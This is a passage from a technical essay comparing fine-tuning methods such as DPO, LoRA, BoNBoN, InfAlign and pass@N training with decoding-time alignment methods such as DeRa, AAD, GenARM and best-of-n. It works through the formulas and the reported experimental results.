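The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. Let $q_w$ be the probability of the preferred response under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $q_l$ be the same ratio for the other response. The loss for each comparison is

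$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l).$$

This is the loss developers use to train a reward model, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the reward. The language model's probabilities define an implicit reward, so fitting the comparisons also aligns the model.

Training usually starts with the two models identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that training makes the preferred response ten times as probable and the rejected response a tenth as probable. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards then differ by 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.489. Each update is also weighted by how wrong the current ordering is. The weight is 0.88 when the rejected response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the preferred response's, and 0.12 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without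 this weighting.

DPO needs only the model being trained and the reference model, and it generates no text during training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and matched or exceeded PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by current standards, but DPO's training setup is simpler at any model size.

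### Training a fraction of the weights

Fine-tuning need not change billions of parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, a small number that the developer chooses, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In LLaMA 7B, an attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and $B$ expands those 8 back to 4,096. The two matrices have

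$$4{,}096 \times 8 + 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$$

weights between them, 0.39% of the original number. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the behaviour of the reference model.

Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 and changed only two kinds of attention matrix, the file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ before deployment and store the sum, so generation takes no longer than with the original weights. An earlier technique, which inserted small extra layers, lengthened a forward pass of GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% when the model handled one short text at a time.

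Whether so few weights can learn as much as full fine-tuning depends on how much information the training data contain. Thinking Machines tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers. On larger datasets, low-rank versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning's peak performance.

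Thinking Machines explains the result for reinforcement learning by comparing the information in the rewards with the number of trainable parameters. The training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. Every attempt earned a one-bit reward for a correct or incorrect answer, so the model had about 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable parameters, almost ten times that number. The argument plausibly extends to preference training, which also supplies little information per response, though these experiments rewarded correctness. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites some direct evidence, an experiment in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B.

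Other comparisons find that LoRA trails full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, training on either about 100,000 example answers or 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both settings, and rank 256 closed the gap only for the example answers. The same 2026 paper reports that LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, under a shared training procedure and with 10 to 20 repeated runs. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason with the help of their own reflections, reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with rank-128 LoRA, a difference of less than one correct answer on 30 problems.

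Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up LoRA. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, and that it learns worse when applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues applied it. The evidence suggests that LoRA nearly matches full fine-tuning for preference training, which involves modest amounts of information, but has a real disadvantage when developers use fine-tuning to add large bodies of knowledge.

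### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Fine-tuning can also take a decoding method as its target. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained a model so that one sample would resemble the winner of n samples. Let $Q(y)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below $y$. Best-of-n returns $y$ only when the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which gives

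$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n\, Q(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Best-of-n sampling with n = 8 makes a response near the top of the ranking almost eight times as probable as before, and a response in the middle one sixteenth as probable. If the reward used to choose the best sample also decides every comparison, a best-of-n response beats a single reference response with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 89% for n = 8. Gui and colleagues show that no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model has a win rate even one percentage point higher, which makes best-of-n a good distribution to imitate.

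To collect training data, they sample n responses to each prompt and keep the best, $y_b$, and the worst, $y_{\text{worst}}$. The simplest objective then raises the probability of the best response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x).$$

With unlimited data this would reproduce best-of-n exactly. In their experiments it barely improved on the reference model, because it learns from one response in n and discards the rest. The second objective uses the worst response too:

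$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - c_n\right]^2, \qquad c_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{k}.$$

The constant $c_n$ is the average amount by which best-of-n changes this log-ratio. It equals 1 for two samples and 18.15 for eight, so developers don't have to tune a beta. But used alone, this objective constrains only the ratio between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the worst falls further. In practice, the lost probability tends to go to very long responses.

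BoNBoN minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoNBoN}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}.$$

Gui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally. The first term keeps the best response probable, and the second makes better use of the data.

They tested the method on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8b. In dialogue, the model trained with n = 8 beat the reference model about 85% of the time with a single sample, close to the theoretical 89% for choosing the best of eight. DPO and IPO, a related method with a squared loss, could reach similar win rates, but only at settings that changed the output much more and nearly doubled the average response length. Both methods also did better when trained on the best and worst of eight samples from the model itself than on the original preference data.

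A reward model judged all these comparisons, so the result shows how closely training imitated selection by that scorer, but is weak evidence of whether people would prefer the responses. Pythia-2.8b is also a small model from 2023. Gui and colleagues suggest that methods that keep sampling during training, such as PPO, may owe their known advantage over methods that use a fixed dataset to an artificial effect, but this remains a conjecture because their baselines did not include PPO.

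### Making rare behaviour common

If the reference model produces a good behaviour in one response in 10,000, best-of-8 sampling yields it for about one prompt in 1,250, and a 50% chance of getting it on a given prompt takes about 6,900 samples. Fine-tuning can use the few successes from many prompts to make such responses more likely. Sampling from the improved model then gives successes more often.

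We can calculate how fast this could work in an idealised case, where the rare behaviour always gets the highest score and each round of training perfectly reproduces best-of-8 from the current model.

| Rounds of training | Chance of the behaviour in one sample | Samples needed from the reference model for the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.64% | 64 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 512 |
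| 4 | 33.6% | 4,096 |
| 5 | 96.2% | 32,768 |

The best of eight winners, each chosen from eight samples, is the best of 64, so each round multiplies the equivalent number of samples by eight. After five rounds, a single response would be as good as the best of 32,768, which is more samples than any service could practically generate for each prompt.

Real training will fall short of this, because the behaviour has to appear in the training samples and the network has to generalise from a few examples to other prompts. Behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly also gains probability, just as good behaviour does. The KL divergence from the reference model would rise from 1.2 after one round to 9.4 after five, and the reward model may be unreliable that far from the reference model.

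The usual penalty for drift is therefore meant to limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from the reference model. With a fixed reference model and beta, further training brings the model closer to the target $\pi^*$ but not past it. If a behaviour appears in one in 10,000 responses from the reference model, it needs a reward advantage of 9.2 times beta to appear in half of the responses from $\pi^*$. That advantage is 0.92 at a beta of 0.1 and 9.2 at a beta of 1.

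*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the reward advantage is too small to outweigh the reference model's bias. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by a reward difference of 0.2, but the reference model writes B a hundred times as often. At a beta of 0.1, the target raises the odds of A relative to B by a factor of 7.4, so B is still far more likely. Only a beta below about 0.043 would reverse the order. The paper shows that in such a case DPO's loss can fall while the model still favours the answer people like less, and that the updates weaken as training continues.

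They also conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning then pursue different objectives, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. Given accurate preference probabilities, the DPO loss for a pair is lowest when the log-ratios match the reward difference, whichever answer the target favours. In this example, the objective that DPO and reinforcement learning share keeps the reference model's poor ordering, and so would a decoder with the same target.

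Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a behaviour until the model produces it. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never earns any reward learns nothing. In GRPO, if every response in a group fails, their rewards are equal, so there are no advantages to learn from. Lambert adds that clipping can stop the update for a rare but important token, such as a key step in an argument, as soon as its probability begins to rise. CISPO, a later method, instead limits the weight of each token's update, so every token continues to contribute.

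*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than training on example answers did. This result fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more common, but it does not show how rare that behaviour was before training.

The argument from reach is strong against best-of-n, where the number of samples needed to find a behaviour grows in proportion to its rarity, and new samples must be drawn for every prompt. It is weaker against guided decoding, because a good guide model can raise the probability of each token in a rare response, so the reference model doesn't have to produce the whole response by chance. ARGS would still miss the response if one of those tokens fell outside its k candidates.

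### Replies from the decoding side

Training a model once is enough only while the goal stays the same. Khanov and colleagues raised this objection to PPO, and Liu and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning static for the same reason. LoRA reduces the resources needed to retrain for a new goal and makes the result easy to swap in, but a developer still has to run the training.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LoRA reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews experiments in which LoRA changed the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning and preserved more of its earlier knowledge, although LoRA's results depended more on the learning rate. A developer who keeps the LoRA matrices separate can remove them to recover the original model. Guided decoding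 never changes the original weights, but the guide can still make a response worse while it is in use.

Many people cannot train the model they use because its owner does not release the weights. Decoding may be their only option. If the service returns only text, they are limited to best-of-n, because tokenwise guidance needs the model's probabilities. Thinking Machines estimates that training with LoRA needs a setup only slightly larger than generation does, so many people who can run an open model on their own hardware could also train it.

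## The case for using both

A fine-tuned model still needs a decoding rule, so developers can align a model both in training and during generation. They can train once, then adjust how strong the training's effect is during decoding. They can also change the training to suit the decoding method if they know the model will write many responses and return only one.

### Changing beta after training

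Developers choose beta before training and learn only afterwards whether they chose well, so they usually train several models at different betas and compare them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, propose DeRa, a method that requires less training. It needs only the reference model and one model trained from it at a known beta. Developers then choose a number $\lambda$ at generation time, and DeRa approximates the model that training at $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. For example, a $\lambda$ of 2 approximates training at half the original beta.

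The derivation starts from the target distribution for $\beta/\lambda$:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{\lambda}.$$

As in the derivation of DPO, $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $Z$ times the ratio of $\pi^*_\beta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this introduces a factor $Z^\lambda$, which is the same for every response and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. What remains is

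$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi^*_{\beta}(y)^{\lambda}.$$

The reward has disappeared, so DeRa needs no reward model during generation. It applies the formula one token at a time. Both networks compute their raw scores for the next token, called logits, and DeRa samples from

$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda h_\theta + (1-\lambda) h_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $h_\theta$ holds the trained model's logits and $h_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the reference model and a $\lambda$ of 1 the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained model.

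In the first section's example, the reference model split two answers 50/50, and the target at a beta of 0.1 split them 88/12. Their log odds are 0 and 2. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives log odds of 1, or a 73/27 split, and a $\lambda$ of 2 gives log odds of 4, or a 98/2 split. These splits are exactly the targets for betas of 0.2 and 0.05, because the whole response is a single choice.

For longer responses the result is only approximate because DeRa, like GenARM, rescales probabilities at every token instead of once at the end. The exact probability of a token depends on how similar the two models' predictions are for everything that could follow it, and the token-level mix doesn't account for this. In the earlier example, the risky opening had endings that earned 6 or −6 with equal chance, and the safe one always earned 4. A model trained perfectly at a beta of 1 takes the risky opening 79% of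 the time. DeRa with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 is meant to match a beta of 2, but it would take the risky opening 66% of the time instead of the correct 58%.

Extrapolation can produce much larger errors. Suppose the risky opening led to the reward of 6 only once in a thousand times. The model trained at a beta of 1 would use that opening in 0.7% of responses. The true target at a beta of 0.2 would use it in 96%, because with so small a beta the rare high reward outweighs a large KL penalty. DeRa with a $\lambda$ of 5 would instead lower the trained model's already low probability, so the opening would almost never appear. A second error arises in practice because the trained network only approximates its own target.

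### How well DeRa predicted retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at other betas. In a toy task, T5-small earned the full reward for any summary within a fixed range of lengths. DeRa and the retrained models obtained similar rewards and produced summaries of similar lengths. In both, summary quality fell as the reward rose, so DeRa also reproduced the retrained models' over-optimisation.

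The more realistic test used T5-Large, trained at a beta of 0.1, to summarise Reddit posts, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the win rates of DeRa and the retrained models were close even when $\lambda$ was above 1. Both methods showed that a beta below 0.1 would have been better. Another measure was how often a model gave the preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the other summary. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as $\lambda$ grew.

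In one example, Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO, was asked how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at a $\lambda$ of 0 and advised strongly against it at 1. At 10 it still refused, but ran words together. PaLM 2 behaved similarly when asked to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding new ones. It invented arguments at a very low $\lambda$ and followed the list at 2, but at 5 it copied the list word for word and produced stray characters.

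In the sweep with Zephyr-7b, scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by GPT-4, were almost as high at a $\lambda$ of 0.5 as at 1. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore retrained the model at a beta of 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in mathematics. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the derivation does not depend on the model. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images, and reports that values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are the most stable.

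DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for generation, because two models have to process every token. Averaging the weights of the two models avoids this but lowers performance. A developer can instead use DeRa to find a good beta and then train one more model with it, as Liu, Guo and colleagues did. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities. In both cases, the developer can use DeRa to try different values of beta without training a model for each, and users receive an ordinary fine-tuned model.

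### Training for best-of-n

If a service will generate several responses and keep the best, the model with the highest average reward may be the wrong one to train. Suppose one model always writes responses with a reward of 6, and another writes responses with rewards of 4 and 7 equally often. For a single response, the first model has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, so ordinary training would favor it. With best-of-4, the second model fails to produce a 7 only one time in 16, so its average rises to 6.81 while the first model's stays at 6.

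In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximize its win rate after selection. The new model and the reference model both go through the same procedure, such as best-of-4, and the objective is how often the new model's result wins, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that for any such procedure, the ordinary objective with some altered reward has the same optimal model. This is a weak result by itself, because the proof builds the altered reward from that optimal model. They also derive equations that the altered reward and the optimal model must jointly satisfy, but solving them exactly is impractical for a real language model.

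Their practical method has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the reference model writes 100 responses. A new response's calibrated reward, $u$, is the share of these that it beats, with ties counted as half.
2. A transformation changes $u$ to suit the decoding procedure. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ works well.
3. PPO trains the model on the transformed reward.

The transformation gives more weight to differences among the best responses. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises $e^{10u}$ by about 13,900, while moving from the 50th to the 60th raises it by 255. A middling response will seldom win a best-of-4 selection, so improving it helps little.

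The same method can prepare a model for an attacker who keeps sampling until a harmful response appears. If 1% of responses to a prompt are harmful, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The worst response then matters most, and the transformation $-e^{-10u}$ concentrates training on responses with low values of $u$.

Balashankar and colleagues tested this with PaLM-2 S. The best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries than with the strongest of several other training methods, including BoNBoN. In the attack setting, which uses the worst of four responses for harmlessness, the gain was up to 5%. A larger PaLM-2 reward model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Training for best-of-2 or best-of-4 also helped at 32 samples, so a developer doesn't have to predict the exact number of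 samples.

### Training for many attempts at a correct answer

The mismatch is easier to see when a program can check answers. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) consider a model that solves a problem half the time. With 100 attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, so raising its success rate on a single attempt to 90% adds almost nothing. Ordinary training keeps raising that rate, although the effort would be better spent on problems the model rarely solves.

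If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer on one attempt, the probability of at least one success in $N$ attempts, a measure known as pass@N, is $1-(1-p)^N$. Training on example answers normally maximises $\log p$. Compute Aligned Training maximises the logarithm of the pass@N probability instead, which multiplies each example's usual update by

$$w = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

With 16 attempts, the weight is 0.93 on a problem with a 1% success rate, 0.40 at 10% and 0.0002 at 50%. Applying the weight takes almost no extra computation.

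Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once.

| Training objective | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| Pass@4 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| Pass@16 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Pass@64 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

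Each model did best at the number of attempts it was trained for. With standard errors of 1.5 to 2.2 points, several of these differences could be due to chance, but the 7.8-point gain at 64 attempts is probably real. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, training for 16 attempts raised the success rate over 32 attempts from 35.8% to 40.0%. Similar training for majority voting, in which the most frequent answer wins, raised accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to as much as 23.0%.

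They also trained a model to generate proteins, using a numerical reward for best-of-n selection. On the task of balancing a given protein's properties, ordinary training gave the better single sample, with a reward of 7.26 compared with at most 5.82 for the models trained for best-of-n. With 32 samples, the best-of-n models averaged about 9.95 and the ordinarily trained model 8.89. On a simpler task, the best-of-n models were better even with one sample, because ordinary training had converged on a mediocre kind of protein and stopped exploring.

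*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the loss on single attempts. It proves that when the updates that improve pass@k conflict with those that improve single attempts, a small enough training step on pass@k improves it but makes single attempts worse. The updates can conflict because training for many attempts emphasises hard prompts, and changes that help on those may hurt on easy ones. A developer who offers both a cheap single-response service and an expensive many-sample one may therefore need two models or a compromise.

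This evidence carries over only partly to human preferences. A program that checks mathematics will identify a correct answer among 64 candidates, but a reward model can pick a poor response because it scores that response too highly. Training a model to produce more varied candidates gives the reward model more chances to pick a good response, but also more chances to make this mistake.

### A DPO model as its own guide

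Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, extract more alignment from a model after DPO training. Their method, Alignment-Aware Decoding or AAD, applies the model's implicit reward to each token:

1. It discards every token whose probability under the DPO model is below a fraction $\alpha$, usually 0.1, of the most probable token's.
2. From the rest, it takes the token with the highest ratio of DPO probability to reference probability.

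Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and the reference model gives them 0.45, 0.15 and 0.01. Greedy decoding would choose the first token. The third has the highest ratio of DPO probability to reference probability, 4, but its DPO probability is below the cutoff of 0.05. AAD therefore chooses the second, whose probability DPO doubled.

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, DeRa's rule approaches the same choice, because the difference between the two models' logits outweighs everything else. AAD in effect sets $\beta$ to zero, which would normally produce gibberish, and relies on the cutoff to keep the text plausible. Berdoz and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.2 worked best.

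This is meant to remove preferences that the aligned model inherited from the reference model. In the earlier example, people slightly preferred answer A, but the reference model favoured B. If the reference model made B 20 times as likely as A, B would still be 2.7 times as likely under the target at a beta of 0.1. AAD would nevertheless choose A if a single token decided between them. If the reference model made B 100 times as likely, A's probability under the target would be only 7% of B's, and the cutoff would remove A.

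AAD obtained the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of six preference datasets and four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It runs two networks for every token, so best-of-2 is a fairer comparison than greedy decoding. For the open model OLMo-2-13B, a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 75.2% of comparisons and to best-of-2 in 65.2%. With the smallest Qwen model, however, AAD won only 44% of the time against greedy decoding from the DPO model on one dataset.

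Forty people also made 502 comparisons of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They preferred AAD to greedy DPO decoding 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four alternatives, the 58.7% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the advantage over greedy DPO decoding is modest and uncertain. Best-of-2 came last, behind the model without DPO, which suggests that it was a weak baseline in this test.

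AAD needs the checkpoint from before DPO, which developers do not always release, and its results with PPO-trained models were mixed. But AAD can also supply training data. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again with AAD's responses as the preferred ones and ordinary samples as the rejected ones. Starting from 10% of the preference data, they produced a model that nearly matched one trained on all of it. The new model did not need AAD to generate responses.

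### What developers disclose

OpenAI describes a commercial service that adds computation during generation to a model it has already trained. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". The *GPT-6 Astra Pro* listing on OpenRouter, which sells access to models, similarly describes that product as GPT-6 Astra in a "pro" mode.

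The developer does not fully explain the method. "Parallel" suggests several attempts at once, but the description doesn't specify how many, whether a reward model selects one or another step combines them, or whether the model was trained with this procedure in mind. The products are therefore evidence that a leading developer pays for extra computation on top of training, but not that it uses guided decoding or that the extra computation serves human preferences rather than accuracy on hard problems.

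### The objection to combining them

A developer who combines fine-tuning with decoding-time alignment trains the model once but needs extra computation for every response. DeRa and AAD roughly double the computation per token, and best-of-64 multiplies it by 64. The extra computation is easiest to justify when it is temporary, as when developers use DeRa to select a beta for retraining or AAD to generate data for another round of DPO.

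The other part of the objection concerns testing, because testing the weights under one decoder does not establish how they behave under another. With the same two sets of weights, Zephyr-7b either explained how to make a fake credit card or refused, depending on $\lambda$. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and evaluates Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks.

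Best-of-n selects from n responses the model wrote, so it can make a behaviour at most n times as frequent. This limit is a reason to accept such proxies up to a point, though it is less reassuring for rare and serious faults than for common ones that tests would detect anyway. The limit does not apply if a further step writes a new answer from several attempts. It also does not apply to AAD, which can choose a less probable token at every position and so produce a response that ordinary sampling almost never would.

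## Whether decoding-time methods align a model as well as fine-tuning

Decoding-time methods avoid a training run, but this is little use if the responses are worse, so any comparison of cost or flexibility depends on how well each approach aligns the model. Precise theoretical results on this exist only for best-of-n. For guided decoding, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

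### The win rate of best-of-n

Suppose a reward model picks the best of n responses from the reference model and then compares it with one more response from that model. All n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. The extra response wins only if it scores highest, which has probability $1/(n+1)$, so the win rate of best-of-n is $n/(n+1)$, or 94.1% for n = 16.

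In exchange, the output moves away from the reference model. Best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability by $nQ^{n-1}$, with $Q$ the share of reference responses that score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over its output gives the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\log Q$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n samples. For n = 16, the result is 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

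Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate that any distribution can reach at a given divergence. A response beats a random reference response with probability $Q$, so the problem is the shared objective with $Q$ in place of the reward. Its solution makes each response more or less probable in proportion to $e^{cQ}$, where a larger $c$ allows a larger divergence. The win rate of that solution is

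$$1 - \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{e^c - 1}.$$

Choosing $c$ to match the divergence of best-of-n gives the following comparison.

| n | Win rate of best-of-n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 16 | 94.12% | 1.84 | 94.13% |
| 64 | 98.46% | 3.17 | 98.46% |

The two distributions are so close because they favour good responses in almost the same way. Near the top of the ranking, $\log Q$ is close to $-(1-Q)$, so $Q^{n-1}$ is close to $e^{-(n-1)(1-Q)}$, which is also an exponential function of $Q$. The factors differ mainly for low-ranking responses, which are rare under both distributions.

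Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, but not necessarily for average reward. Win rate counts a slight improvement and a large one equally, so another distribution could have a higher average reward at the same divergence from the original model. The calculation also assumes that the same reward model selects the responses and determines which ones win. Still, the result counters one possible objection to decoding, that leaving the weights unchanged forces a worse trade-off between quality and divergence.

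Early experiments agree with the theory. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which best-of-n had a very good win rate for its divergence from the original model, even better than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

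Gui and colleagues suggest a reason for such results. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has to estimate the divergence from a limited number of samples, and training can exploit errors in that estimate. In their experiments, large changes in response length barely changed the estimated divergence. Best-of-n doesn't need the estimate, since the choice of n limits how far it drifts from the original model.

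### Why the divergence formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many researchers have used as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. The derivation of the formula as an exact value treats the n samples as different responses, but a language model can generate the same response twice.

Their example is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, where the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability $1/2^n$. However large n becomes, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the better output is always returned. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The win rate is also lower than $n/(n+1)$. It is about 75% if a tie counts as half a win, because the reference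 model itself gives the better output half the time.

The error is tiny for long, open-ended responses. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With n = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be larger for yes-or-no questions and short factual answers, where a few responses may take up most of the probability.

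Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the divergence from the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned. If that probability is $\varepsilon$, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 16 samples and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, this gives the correct 0.69. For very rare responses it gives $\log n$, which is too high by almost one nat, and their full estimator corrects for that. They conjecture, without proof, that the full estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

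The error matters when comparing the two approaches on a plot of win rate against divergence. If the divergence is calculated from the formula for best-of-n but measured for the fine-tuned model, the plot can overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model and make it look less efficient than it is.

### GenARM against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared guided decoding with DPO under unusually well-matched conditions. GenARM's guide model and the DPO model started from the same version of LLaMA-7B and were trained with LoRA for one epoch on the same dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 then judged responses to 300 prompts. The experiment also included ARGS, Transfer-Q and CARDS, three decoding methods that use ordinary reward models. Transfer-Q extends each candidate token by 20 more tokens before scoring it, while CARDS generates and scores short segments of text.

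| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

GenARM scored 51.4% against DPO, counting ties as half. Xu and colleagues say that GenARM slightly outperforms DPO, and they report error margins below 0.6 points. Those margins are too small to include the variation from sampling only 300 prompts, which alone produces a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the score is not distinguishable from a tie. DPO clearly beat ARGS, which it did not do in Khanov and colleagues' small OPT experiment, where ARGS's own reward model graded the responses.

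Xu and colleagues then tested whether a small guide could align larger models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and used it with three sizes of Tulu 2, an open model family from 2023. For comparison with fine-tuning, they used the DPO versions that Tulu 2's developers had released at each size. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark with 805 prompts, the result depended on which model the guided model was compared with.

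| Opponent | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B without DPO | GenARM ahead of DPO | GenARM just behind | GenARM achieved over 70% of DPO's gain |
| Each other | GenARM ahead | GenARM ahead | GenARM slightly behind |
| GPT-4 | Level | Level | GenARM achieved 50% of DPO's gain, or over 60% after adjusting for length |

At 70 billion parameters, DPO trained the whole model, while GenARM used a guide a tenth of that size. The gap between them may come from the small guide rather than from decoding itself, and separating the two explanations would require a 70-billion-parameter guide. GenARM still achieved more than half of DPO's gain, which is useful for a developer who cannot train the large model.

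Against GPT-4, best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model had a higher length-adjusted win rate than both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its much shorter responses, which the adjustment favours when the opponent's responses are long. They point out that best-of-16 lost to GenARM in every direct comparison. The order of these methods can therefore reverse when the opponent changes.

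### Choosing among 64 responses

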